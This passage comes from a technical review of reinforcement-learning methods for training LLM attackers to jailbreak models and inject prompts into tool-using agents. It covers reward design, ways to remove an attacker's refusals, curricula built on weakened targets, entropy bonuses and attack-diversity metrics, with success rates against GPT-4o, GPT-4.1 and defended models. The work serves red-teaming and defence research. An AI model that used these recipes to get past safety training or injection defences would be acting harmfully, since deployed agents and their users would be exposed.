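| Nellessen and Kachman | Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | All | Four A100s (40 GB) |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Hermes-4-14B, in 4 bits | 32 | All attention and feed-forward | One RTX PRO 6000 (48 GB) |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Qwen3.5-9B | 64 | All linear layers | Four A100s (80 GB) |

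The hardware figures exclude models that the researchers accessed over the internet. *Learning to Attack and Defend* used GPT-4.1 as both target and judge, so its four cards ran only part of the computation.

### Does a small adapter limit the attacker?

In mathematics training, an adapter seems to work as well as training every weight. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, using a policy gradient with the group's average as the baseline. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were almost identical.

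They had expected this because a reward carries so little information. At one bit per answer, one of their runs gave the model at most 320,000 bits to learn from, far fewer than the roughly 3 million weights in a rank-1 adapter. The roughly 99,000 attacks in Wen and colleagues' schedule would supply less than a third as many bits.

The calculation shows that a small adapter has enough capacity, but not that training will find the right weights or that a low-rank change can produce the required behaviour. The evidence for those two points comes from the experiments, which were all on mathematics. None of the four studies in the table reports comparing ranks, or LoRA with full training, for an attacker. Ziakas and colleagues tried ranks 4, 8 and 16 but didn't publish separate results, and Markasserithodi and colleagues list using only one LoRA configuration as a limitation. Comparing success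 rates between the studies can't settle the question either, because their targets and goals differ.

The result may carry over. An attacker must at least stop refusing, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* cites earlier work in which GRPO removed a model's safety training with a single harmful prompt and a few steps. A change that small should fit into a small adapter, but learning to write many different kinds of attack may need a larger one.

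A poor choice of adapter placement or learning rate could be mistaken for a lack of capacity. In Thinking Machines' tests, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with about the same number of weights, so Ziakas and colleagues' attackers might have learned more with a different placement. The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full training, so a tester who reuses a rate from full training may get a weak attacker and wrongly blame the rank.

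### Starting models that refuse

A model with safety training may refuse to write attacks, and if it always refuses, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Llama-3.2-3B, which kept refusing throughout training and never learned to attack.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The program starts the model's answer with the number of a list's first item, and the model usually continues the list instead of refusing. They fine-tune the model on these outputs without filtering them. Afterwards, it writes attacks in the right format without being given the number. The model wrote all the training text itself except the opening characters, so this step doesn't teach it any particular strategy.

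Models that reason before answering can talk themselves out of the task. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on none of the AdvBench test goals before training in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The researchers therefore had the judge score its reasoning for commitment to the task ($m$), conciseness ($n$) and faithfulness to the goal ($\phi$), each out of 10, and added this reward:

$$\frac{m\,(n + \phi)}{200}$$

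If the model refuses to attack in its reasoning, $m$ is close to zero and so is the reward. The model stopped refusing after about ten steps, and the trained attacker succeeded on 79.1 percent of the goals.

Some safety-trained models don't need this kind of help. Padmakumar and colleagues chose an ordinary Qwen3-8B over an uncensored model as their starting point. Given detailed instructions, it produced some working attacks even before GRPO, which then improved it on both familiar and new goals. The reward was lowest for output that contained no readable attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for a successful one.

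### Removing refusals is not enough

If refusal were the only obstacle, a tester could use a model without safety training and skip reinforcement learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested this with several models from which researchers had removed refusals. One method, abliteration, erases a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. Another, GRP-Obliteration, uses GRPO to reward harmful answers. The third is ordinary fine-tuning on unsafe examples. The table shows success rates against GPT-4.1 on held-out AdvBench goals, in percent:

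| Model | Treatment | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 15.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained as an attacker | 72.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 23.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GRP-Obliteration | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Trained as an attacker | 79.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GRP-Obliteration | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abliteration | 14.1 | 10.8 |
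| GPT-4o | Unsafe fine-tuning | 2.5 | 11.6 |

All five trained attackers scored between 72.5 and 90 percent. Eight of the ten set-ups with refusals removed scored between 2.5 and 22.5 percent. The other two were Qwen2.5-14B with several messages, at 52.5 percent, and GPT-4o, at 45.8 percent when it followed Crescendo, a scripted method that gradually escalates a conversation.

The most informative comparison is between versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the only model whose unmodified version is in the table. Removing its refusals didn't help, so refusal wasn't what held it back. Its success rate with several messages was slightly lower than before. The researchers conclude that removing refusals is necessary but insufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the model. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on nothing before training, which fits their conclusion, but Qwen2.5-14B reached 59.1 percent without modification.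 The researchers didn't train an attacker from a model with its refusals removed, so their results don't show whether that would be a better starting point.

The attacker's size mattered less after training. When attackers could send several messages, the 14-billion-parameter model was more than twice as successful as the 7-billion one before training, but both reached a 90 percent success rate afterward. The larger model still did better on HarmBench, with a success rate of 91 percent against 84.5 percent.

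The attacker's starting instructions are also a design choice. Markasserithodi and colleagues gave their attacker no examples or strategies and asked only for a rewrite that kept the original intent, but it still arrived at fictional and role-play framings. Advice can make an untrained attacker worse. When Nellessen and Kachman added a persona and strategic tips to Qwen2.5-7B's instructions, its success rate fell from 40.7 to 28.3 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.1 to 9.5 percent against DeepSeek V3.1.

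### Writing every turn in advance

A conversation lets an attacker prepare the ground before making its real request. It also makes training harder, because each extra turn multiplies the possible conversations. Feng and colleagues simplify the problem by having the attacker write all its messages at once. Given a goal $g$, it produces

$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)$$

The program then sends the messages to the target one at a time. The target answers each one with the earlier conversation in its context, but the attacker never receives the answers. In this "open-loop" design, the attacker searches only over its own messages, not over every combination of messages and replies. The program can also generate many attacks in one batch, although the target still has to answer every turn.

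To set the reward, GPT-4.1-mini scores only the target's last reply, for harm, detail and fit with the goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* later adapted this formula for its own reply score. The attacker earns a separate point for correct formatting, which keeps its list of messages readable. Feng and colleagues argue that scripts written without access to the target's replies are also less prone to drift, where a polite deflection by the target leads the conversation towards something harmless.

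Their main attacker started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained against another copy of the same model. It succeeded on an average of 80.1 percent of AdvBench goals across three targets, while the best alternative averaged 46.2 percent. But they trained on 80 percent of AdvBench and tested on all of it, so most of the test goals had appeared in training. The attacker's 75 percent average on HarmBench is better evidence of how well it handles new goals.

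These results don't show that writing messages in advance works better than replying to the target. The methods in the comparison that reply, such as Crescendo, follow templates and involve no training, so the difference may come from the training. On GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant target, a version of the attacker built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 36 percent on AdvBench and Crescendo scored 21.2 percent, but with the same judge on HarmBench, both scored 15.1 percent.

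Feng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns during training between 1 and 10, using a 3-billion-parameter attacker. Success peaked at 7 turns and was lower at 10. They suspect that a model this small can't reliably write ten good messages in advance. The total length of the attacks followed the same pattern, so the benefit may have come from more text as well as more turns.

### Replying to the target

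In the "closed-loop" alternative, the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message:

$$q_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the target's reply to message $q_t$. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trains this way, starting from an attacker that has already learned to succeed with one message. Conversations last up to three turns in training and five in testing. The judge scores every reply, and each turn becomes a separate training example with its own reward. The conversation ends if a reply scores above 0.9, which saves queries and keeps the attacker from training on messages sent after it has succeeded.

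Per-turn rewards tell the attacker which message got the harmful reply, but they can undervalue preparation. Suppose two conversations pursue the same goal. In conversation A, two harmless-looking questions lead up to a third that succeeds. In B, every reply is mildly harmful. The table compares the advantages when each turn has its own reward with those when all turns share the reward for the final reply, leaving out the attacker's other rewards:

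| Message | Reply score | Advantage from its own reward | Advantage from the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.00 | −1.17 | +1 |
| A, second | 0.20 | −0.48 | +1 |
| A, third | 0.95 | +2.08 | +1 |
| B, each | 0.30 | −0.14 | −1 |

With per-turn rewards, the update discourages the opening of the successful conversation more than anything in the failed one. The shared reward credits the opening, but would credit it just as much if it had contributed nothing. AdvGRPO partly offsets the disadvantage to openings with a separate judge score for the attacker's messages, which takes into account how well the whole series escalates. Openings still remain at a disadvantage, because the program pools all turns of all conversations for the same goal into one group, and early replies will usually score lower than late ones.

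*Learning to Attack and Defend* tested both kinds of attacker against GPT-4.1, using the attackers that Feng and colleagues had released:

| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, 14B, one message | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B, replies to the target | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| SEMA, 3B, writes in advance | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| SEMA, 14B, writes in advance | 92.5 | 84.5 |

The AdvBench difference is too small to matter on a test of about 130 goals. On HarmBench, replying to the target led by 6.5 points at equal model size, and by 9 to 10.5 points against three other targets. The researchers think SEMA may have overfitted to strategies that suit AdvBench, which both methods used for training.

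Another possible explanation is that SEMA had trained on many of the test goals. Its training set was 80 percent of AdvBench, so it would overlap with the "held-out" goals unless the two projects divided the benchmark in the same way. That overlap would raise SEMA's score on AdvBench but not on HarmBench, which is the pattern in the results. AdvGRPO had an advantage against GPT-4.1 because it had trained against that model, while SEMA had trained against small Llama models. Neither team trained the same attacker both with and without the replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading them.

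Extra turns also give an attacker extra chances. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 23.3 percent of the time with one message and 59.1 percent with up to five. Five independent attempts with a 23.3 percent chance each would succeed at least once 73 percent of the time. Some goals are harder than others, so the figure for repeated attempts would be lower, but it might still match the 59.1 percent achieved in conversation. A fair test of conversation would compare it with the same number of separate single messages.

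### Why one attacker learned to give short orders

Slingshot learned to give short, forceful instructions, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate persuasion. Its target was an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, with access to tools in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Slingshot had no tools and could only talk to the agent. It tried to get the agent to misuse its tools, for example by revealing private data. A program checked which tools the agent had used.

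The reward gave one point for success and up to one more for how coherent a judge found the strategy. Refusals, gibberish and conversations that the agent broke off reduced the total. Without the judge's score, the final success rate was 58.5 percent instead of 67. Nellessen and Kachman trained with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, because it is better at exploring unlikely tokens that turn out to earn high rewards.

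The trained attacker's 67 percent success rate was measured on 41 held-out tasks, where the untrained attacker had succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. The gap is partly due to selection, since the tasks were chosen so that the untrained model succeeded at most 6 percent of the time and the agent usually refused. But selection can't explain the trained attacker's high success rate. The agent's refusal rate also fell from 66.8 to 10 percent.

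Nellessen and Kachman then compared an attacker limited to one message with one allowed three. Success peaked at 73.1 percent for the first and 77.4 percent for the second, and both ended up writing prompts of about 70 tokens. They conclude that persuasion over several turns was unnecessary against this target. But neither attacker could have carried out the long, gradual approach that worked for the jailbreak attackers, because the first had 1,024 tokens in a single message and the second had only 64 tokens in each of its three.

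The tasks are probably a larger part of the explanation. A jailbreak has to draw out a detailed harmful text, and the surrounding story can change whether the target writes it. Slingshot needed the agent to take a particular action with its tools, and agents are built to carry out instructions. The agent may not treat a message as suspicious if it looks like a routine command.

The rewards also differed. AdvGRPO rewarded its attacker for well-paced escalation, and SEMA told its attacker to write a series of messages from the start. Slingshot's reward had no term for using more turns, so one successful order scored as well as a long successful conversation. The long conversations in the jailbreak studies may therefore partly reflect what the researchers rewarded or requested.

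Short orders may also exploit a weakness that only some models have. The one-message version of Slingshot succeeded 57.8 percent of the time against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 1 percent or less against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. On those three it did worse than the untrained attacker given the same kind of instructions. If a single-message attacker fails on such a target, a longer conversation might still succeed.

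## When almost every attack fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attacks, so the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails. Only a few groups are wasted this way when the target is weak, but nearly all of them can be when it is well defended.

If each attack on a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attacks contains at least one success and one failure with probability

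$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 98.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Larger groups don't make successes more common. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 attacks contain one success on average, whatever the group size. Doubling the group size nearly doubles the share of useful groups, but the same number of attacks then fills only half as many groups.

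Replacing uniform groups with new ones, as DAPO does, has the same limit. It suits mathematics, where trainers can pick problems of medium difficulty. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, point out that a red-teamer can't choose how strong the target's defences are, so DAPO would discard almost the whole batch. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, collecting 96 useful groups of 16 for a single update would take about 97,000 attacks, nearly as many as in the whole training schedule of Wen and colleagues.

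### The useful share in real runs

Tava measured the share of useful groups in the three co-trained runs of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which used groups of 16. The share rose from 39 to 89 percent during training, while the median success rate rose from 4.2 to 40.1 percent. At those success rates, the formula predicts shares of about 50 percent and nearly 100 percent. The measured shares are lower, probably because goals differ in difficulty. Attacks almost always fail on some goals and almost always succeed on others, so these goals produce few mixed groups.

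A starting success rate of 4 percent is easily high enough for training. At 0.1 percent, the program would find fewer than four useful groups among its 96 about 93 percent of the time. It skips the update when that happens and ends the run after six skips in a row, so about two in three runs would end without a single update.

A tester can check for this problem before training by sampling the untrained attacker. If 1,000 attacks produce no success, the average success rate is probably below 0.3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), and fewer than 5 percent of groups of 16 would be useful. Training then needs either a way to make successes more common or a reward that gives different failures different scores.

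### An easy target alongside the hard one

Wen and colleagues first tried plain GRPO. The resulting attacker reached a success rate of about 60 percent against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special defence against injections. Its success rate stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the Llama model with extra training to ignore injected instructions.

An attacker trained first against the easy model and then against GPT-4o still earned almost no reward in the second stage, because it had overfitted to the easy model. But partway through the first stage, some of its attacks had also worked on the robust model. Wen and colleagues therefore designed RL-Hammer, a recipe that trains against both models from the start.

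The attacker's instructions tell it to plan a strategy and then rewrite the goal without changing the content, perhaps adding text before and after. Besides the 310 training goals, the researchers set aside 100 InjecAgent cases for validation and 100 for testing. Each attack goes to both targets, and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it works on both} \\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on the robust target} \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on the easy target} \\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither} \end{cases}$$

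With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is the fraction of targets on which the attack works. Suppose three of eight attacks work on the easy target and none on the robust one. Without the easy target, the group would be useless. With it, the three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. If one of the three also works on the robust target, its advantage becomes +2.12, while the other two get less than before. The table shows a slightly larger case, with one attack that works on both, three that work only on the easy target and four that fail:

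| Result of the attack | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Works on both targets | 1 | +1.98 |
| Works only on the easy target | 0.5 | +0.54 |
| Works on neither | 0 | −0.90 |

The easy target stops helping once every attack works on it. All the attacks then earn at least 0.5, and the group is useful only if some of them also work on the robust target. By that point, the easy target must have led the attacker to an occasional success on the robust target.

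In the ablations (experiments that remove one part of the method at a time), the reward stayed close to zero throughout when the attacker trained on the robust target alone. Joint training eventually earned high rewards on both targets. Replacing partial credit with a hard reward made training much slower and produced a substantially weaker attacker. The paper presents these results as reward curves, which show that joint training and partial credit both help, but not how many percentage points each adds to the attack success rate.

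The best-known result is on GPT-4o, an older model from 2024. The untrained attacker and one trained only on the easy model both failed on all 100 test cases, while an attacker trained on both models together succeeded 98 percent of the time. For GPT-5, the researchers added GPT-5-mini as a third target, between the other two in difficulty. InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the agent has only two tools. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools in its environment, the method reached a 51 percent success rate against GPT-4o. The agent carried out the attacker's instruction only 63 percent of the time even when the user gave it directly, so 51 percent is closer to the ceiling than it looks.

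Joint training doubles the number of target calls, but half of them go to a small open model on the tester's own hardware. The bill for a hosted target therefore doesn't double, though it is already large. Wen and colleagues list the number of queries as their main limitation and warn that a provider might detect and ban an attacker that sends so many.

### Why a small reward for formatting can take over

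RL-Hammer also requires the attacker to put its final text between two markers, and rewards an attack only if it works and follows this format. Without this rule, the attacker wrote extremely long, repetitive prompts and sometimes gibberish.

The researchers also tried giving a separate reward for correct formatting. The attacker quickly learned to format its text and neglected the attack, even when the formatting reward had a small weight. A small weight doesn't help because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If every attack in a group fails, the rewards differ only in formatting, and the division scales even tiny differences up to full-sized advantages.

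Padmakumar and colleagues gave failed attacks a slightly higher reward if they were well-formed, and their attacker still learned. But their attacker sometimes succeeded even before training, so the attacks in a group less often differed only in format. The same risk applies to any partial reward for an easy step, such as getting past an input filter.

### Comparing one failure with another

Chen and colleagues leave the target as it is and add a second model that compares attacks. In their method, AutoInject, a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the program adds to a fixed injection message from AgentDojo. GPT-4o-mini then compares the new suffix with the best one so far:

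1. It receives the attacker's goal, the user's task and both suffixes.
2. It reasons about which suffix is more likely to work.
3. It ends with a 1 if the new suffix is better and a 0 otherwise.
4. The program reads the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to the two digits and converts them into a score between 0 and 1.

The score differs between attacks even if all of them fail. The full reward is

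$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{attack}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{compare}}$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ shows whether the attack worked and $r_{\text{user}}$ whether the agent also completed the user's task. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget. It falls to 0.5, then to 0.3, and stays at 0.1 for the second half.

Early in training, the comparison score can make a failed attack earn more reward than a successful one. A failed attack that leaves the user's task intact and gets a comparison score of 0.95 earns 0.3 + 0.76 = 1.06. A successful attack that disrupts the user's task and gets a comparison score of 0.10 earns only 0.78. In the second half of training, the successful attack earns more, with 0.71 against 0.40 for the failed one.

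The falling weight may cause a different problem. The published procedure replaces the reference suffix only when a new one earns a higher total reward than the reference earned when it was first scored. A failed suffix that earned 1.06 early on would remain the reference even after a later attack succeeded but disrupted the user's task, because such a success can earn at most 0.8 by then. If the code works as published, later suffixes may be compared with one that never worked. Rescoring the reference whenever the weight changes would fix this.

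Chen and colleagues tested the comparison and the GRPO training separately on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases. The table gives success rates in percent, with up to 260 tries per case:

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no comparison | 90.5 | 17.4 |
| Comparison only | 88.3 | 19.4 |
| Training only | 95.1 | 25.0 |
| Training and comparison | 97.7 | 36.6 |

The comparison makes little difference on the easier target. On the harder one, it adds 2 points without training and nearly 12 with training. This is consistent with the comparison being useful mainly as a training signal. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the last two GPT-5-nano results overlap (19 to 33 percent and 29 to 45 percent).

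Each pair of a user task and an attacker's goal needs its own training run. A run that uses its whole budget takes about an hour and a half on one older graphics card, and most of that time is spent waiting for the target to respond. Running all 949 AgentDojo pairs would take at most about 1,400 hours and 247,000 queries.

### Imitation first, then weakened copies

*Jailbreak-R1* prepares the attacker in two stages before it attacks any target. The first is imitation learning. The researchers filtered a public collection of jailbreaks down to 2,000 varied examples, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write new attacks in the same manner, each with a plan, and fine-tuned the same model on the results. This raises the success rate at the start of reinforcement learning, when the formula shows that a higher rate is most needed.

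The second stage uses GRPO, but the reward doesn't depend on a target. A small classifier checks whether each attack still pursues its goal. Attacks that pass earn one point, plus up to one more for differing from the others in their group. These rewards vary within a group even if no attack would work. This stage reduced the number of tries needed for a successful jailbreak but didn't raise the overall success rate much.

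In the third stage, the attacker began training against targets, following a curriculum that ran from the weakest to the strongest. The researchers made three weakened copies of a target model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions and answers. They trained the weakest copy on these examples three times, the next twice and the strongest once. With batches of eight, the strongest copy received only about 13 small updates, so it was presumably close to the original.

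The reward rose steadily when the researchers used the curriculum of weakened copies, but never when they skipped it and trained against the original model. The attacker could learn without the imitation stage, although imitation helped. Across eight unweakened models, the version trained without imitation succeeded on 55.9 percent of HarmBench goals on average, compared with 65.2 percent for the full method.

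The curriculum requires permission to fine-tune the target. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone has it for an open model. An outsider testing a hosted model would have to weaken a different model and hope that the attacks carry over to the hosted one. An attacker that starts by imitating known jailbreaks may stick to them and miss weaknesses that nobody has found.

### Keeping the attacker from settling too early

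Yin and colleagues change the update and leave the target and the reward alone. They argue that the rare successes can themselves harm training, because GRPO makes any phrasing that happens to work more likely. The attacker's next attempts are then more alike, which lowers its chance of finding anything better.

They track this with entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

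$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the attacker gives a single next token all the probability, and about 0.5 when it splits the probability 80/20 between two tokens. In plain GRPO training against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the entropy collapsed while the average reward was still near zero.

PISmith, their method, adds a bonus for entropy, but only when it falls below 0.5. Without that cap, the bonus would dominate the update while rewards are scarce, and the attacks would turn into random words. The method also multiplies the advantage of each successful attack. Both adjustments depend on the average reward $\bar{r}$:

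$$\text{bonus weight} = 0.001 + 0.009\,k, \qquad \text{multiplier} = 1 + 4k, \qquad k = \max(0,\; 1 - 2\bar{r})$$

The bonus uses the average over the current training step, and the multiplier uses the group's average. When nothing succeeds, the bonus has ten times its base weight. Both adjustments shrink as successes become common, and the multiplier is back to 1 at a success rate of 50 percent.

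PISmith uses groups of 15 attacks. When only one attack in a group succeeds, plain GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.74 and each failure −0.27. PISmith multiplies the successful attack's advantage by 4.47, to +16.7.

The multiplier mainly changes the size of the step. Averaged over all attacks, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, so the average gradient of the failures points opposite to that of the successes. In a large group, giving the successes more weight therefore lengthens the update without changing its direction. With a success rate of one in 15, the step is about 4.2 times as long. Hard goals get larger steps than easy ones, which may be what helps. Yin and colleagues justify the multiplier by saying that the many failures otherwise drown out the few successes. That isn't quite right, because even without it the 14 failures add up to −3.74 and exactly balance the one success.

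They trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, which took 15,000 queries. They then tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it hadn't trained on. With one try per case, the average success rates were:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Multiplier only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

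The bonus accounts for most of the gain, and the multiplier is of little use without it. This makes sense, since a larger step towards a success does nothing until the attacker finds one. The attacker's instructions also helped, by telling it to present the injection as a recent update to the document. Plain GRPO failed with the same instructions, so they can't explain the difference between the versions, but the update rule alone didn't produce the 87 percent.

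More varied training data helped further. Adding 200 examples from two other datasets raised the average from 87 to 99 percent. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, adding tasks from a second agent benchmark raised the success rate from 24 to 52 percent. A wider range of tasks probably includes some easier ones, which would supply early successes. Adding data may also have increased the total number of attacks, so the gains may not be due entirely to variety.

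The multiplier amplifies the effect of scoring errors. If the only success in a group is a false positive, the attacker takes the same enlarged step towards it. This matters because the judge in the 13-benchmark test, GPT-4o-mini, was told to accept a reply that followed the main intent of the injected task even if it did not match every detail.

### Two views of the reference penalty

PISmith and RL-Hammer both drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Wen and colleagues' ablation, the attacker earned nearly perfect rewards with a penalty weight of zero, but noticeably lower rewards with a weight of even 0.01.

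Yin and colleagues explain why the penalty is a poor way to keep an attacker exploring. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Reducing the first part raises the attacker's entropy, which is useful. Reducing the second, the cross-entropy, pulls the attacker back towards text the starting model would have written, and that model is poor at attacking. The entropy bonus keeps only the first part.

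AutoInject is a partial counterexample. For most targets, it used a penalty weight of 1.0, a hundred times the weight that hindered RL-Hammer, and the attacker still improved. But the attacker writes only a short suffix, and each run lasts at most 260 queries, which leaves little time to drift. A strong penalty probably does more damage in longer runs, where the attacker has to move far from its starting point.

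### What the helpers assume about the target

An easy target or a comparison model helps only if it leads the attacker to attacks that work on the real target. Chen and colleagues object to RL-Hammer for a different reason. They describe it as adding a weaker model to the target environment, and call this a strong assumption because attackers rarely have access to the target system.

RL-Hammer's design partly answers this objection. The easy target is a separate open model that the tester can run on a private machine, while the real target receives ordinary queries and stays unchanged. The tester must know enough about the setting to recreate it for the easy model, including the user's request and the tool output that carries the attack. A company testing its own product has this information, as does anyone using a public benchmark. The objection has some force for an outsider attacking a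 private application, but it also applies to AutoInject, whose attacker and comparison model both receive the user's task.

Yin and colleagues suspect that an undefended model and a well-defended one give the attacker mismatched signals. When they reran RL-Hammer on their 13 benchmarks, it averaged 48 percent, compared with PISmith's 87. On InjecAgent, though, the two scored 98 and 99 percent against the same target. The mismatch may depend on the task, or RL-Hammer may have scored lower on the 13 benchmarks for another reason, such as its lack of an entropy bonus.

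The assumptions in a comparison model are harder to see. AutoInject's instructions to GPT-4o-mini describe a better suffix as one that uses more sophisticated techniques, such as encoding or obfuscation. But Wen and colleagues' attacker often succeeded with plain, polite sentences, and Slingshot did so with short orders. If GPT-4o-mini follows the instructions, it could rate such attacks lower. It also isn't shown the target's response, so it can't tell whether a failed attack came close.

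None of these helpers can create a false success if the final test counts only what happened on the real target, but they can hide a real weakness by leading the attacker away from it. If training with one helper ends with a zero success rate, the tester should try another, preferably an easy target from a different model family, before calling the real target robust.

Once a few attacks have succeeded on the real target, researchers can use the training log to check whether an easy target is useful. Attacks that work on the easy target should succeed on the real one more often than attacks that don't. If the two rates are the same, the partial credit for beating the easy target is training the attacker to do something that doesn't help against the real one.

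## Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker that learns to succeed usually ends up repeating a few kinds of attack. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 already did this, and newer algorithms have not solved the problem. Repetition hardly matters if a tester needs only one working attack, but it matters a great deal when the goal is to list the target's weaknesses or collect attacks for training a defence.

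### Nothing in the objective pays for variety

Training maximises the attacker's average reward, which does not measure variety. If 1,000 different attacks always work, an attacker that writes each of them equally often has an average reward of 1, and so does an attacker that writes the same one every time.

Real attacks differ in how often they succeed, and the objective is highest when the attacker puts all its probability on the best one, even if the others are nearly as good. Suppose half of an attacker's output is in style A, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, and half is in style B, which succeeds 47 percent of the time. Under a crude training rule that copies the successes, each style grows in proportion to its success rate, so the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 60/47, or 1.28, in every round. After ten rounds, style A makes up 92 percent of the attacks, but the overall success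 rate has risen only from 53.5 to 59 percent.

GRPO pushes in the same direction. On average, style B scores below the rest of its group, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it works almost half the time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this a little, but Tava kept it weak and Wen and colleagues dropped it.

Luck can also decide which style the attacker settles on. If two styles work equally well, one will still succeed more often in some early batch, and the update will make the attacker use it more. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that different random seeds led their attacker to different strategies, from polite requests to stern commands.

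### Attack diversity retention

Tava tracks the narrowing with a measure called attack diversity retention, or ADR. The untrained attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 goals that training never uses, and the attacker repeats the exercise after every update. An embedding model converts each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For goal $b$ after update $u$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between all pairs of attacks on that goal, where identical texts have a distance of 0. Then

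$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

The sums include only the goals that had at least two valid attacks both before and after training, usually 25 of the 26. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. In one of Tava's runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, an ADR of 0.60.

The measure compares attacks only with others on the same goal, so differences between goals can't hide repetition. It doesn't account for how good the attacks are, so random gibberish might score well. Tava therefore discards invalid attacks and also reports success rates.

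### Three runs in which both sides learned

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three co-trained runs with different seeds. Tava counted an attacker as narrower if its ADR and the whole 95 percent confidence interval were below 0.75 while its attacks still worked. All three runs met this criterion after 24 attacker updates, and none had met it at the two earlier checks:

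| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Goals achieved on the first try, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals achieved on the first try, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The success rates are against the original target, so they don't depend on how much each run's own target had learned.

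The decline was uneven. Run 2's ADR reached 1.66 after its second update, and Run 1's stayed above 1 for the first eight updates. In at least some runs, attackers seem to explore before they settle.

Tava also used embeddings to sort the successful attacks into seven families. Requests for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53 percent of successes in the first three updates to 16 percent in the last three. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14 to 63 percent.

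A more varied mix of families doesn't always come with a higher ADR. Run 1 ended with 79 percent of its successes in one family. Run 3 ended with its successes spread over four families, none above 32 percent, but its ADR was just as low. An attacker can evidently keep several strategies and still write each of them in an increasingly uniform way. In one run, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130, even as the mix of families became more balanced.

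The exact figures should be treated with caution for two reasons. Tava decided to stop after seeing that all three runs were clearly below 0.75 at update 22, which makes the final confidence intervals look better than they should. Attacks also got longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. Some narrowing therefore remains after the adjustment, but the evidence that it exceeded a quarter is weaker.

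### A frozen target narrows the attacks sooner

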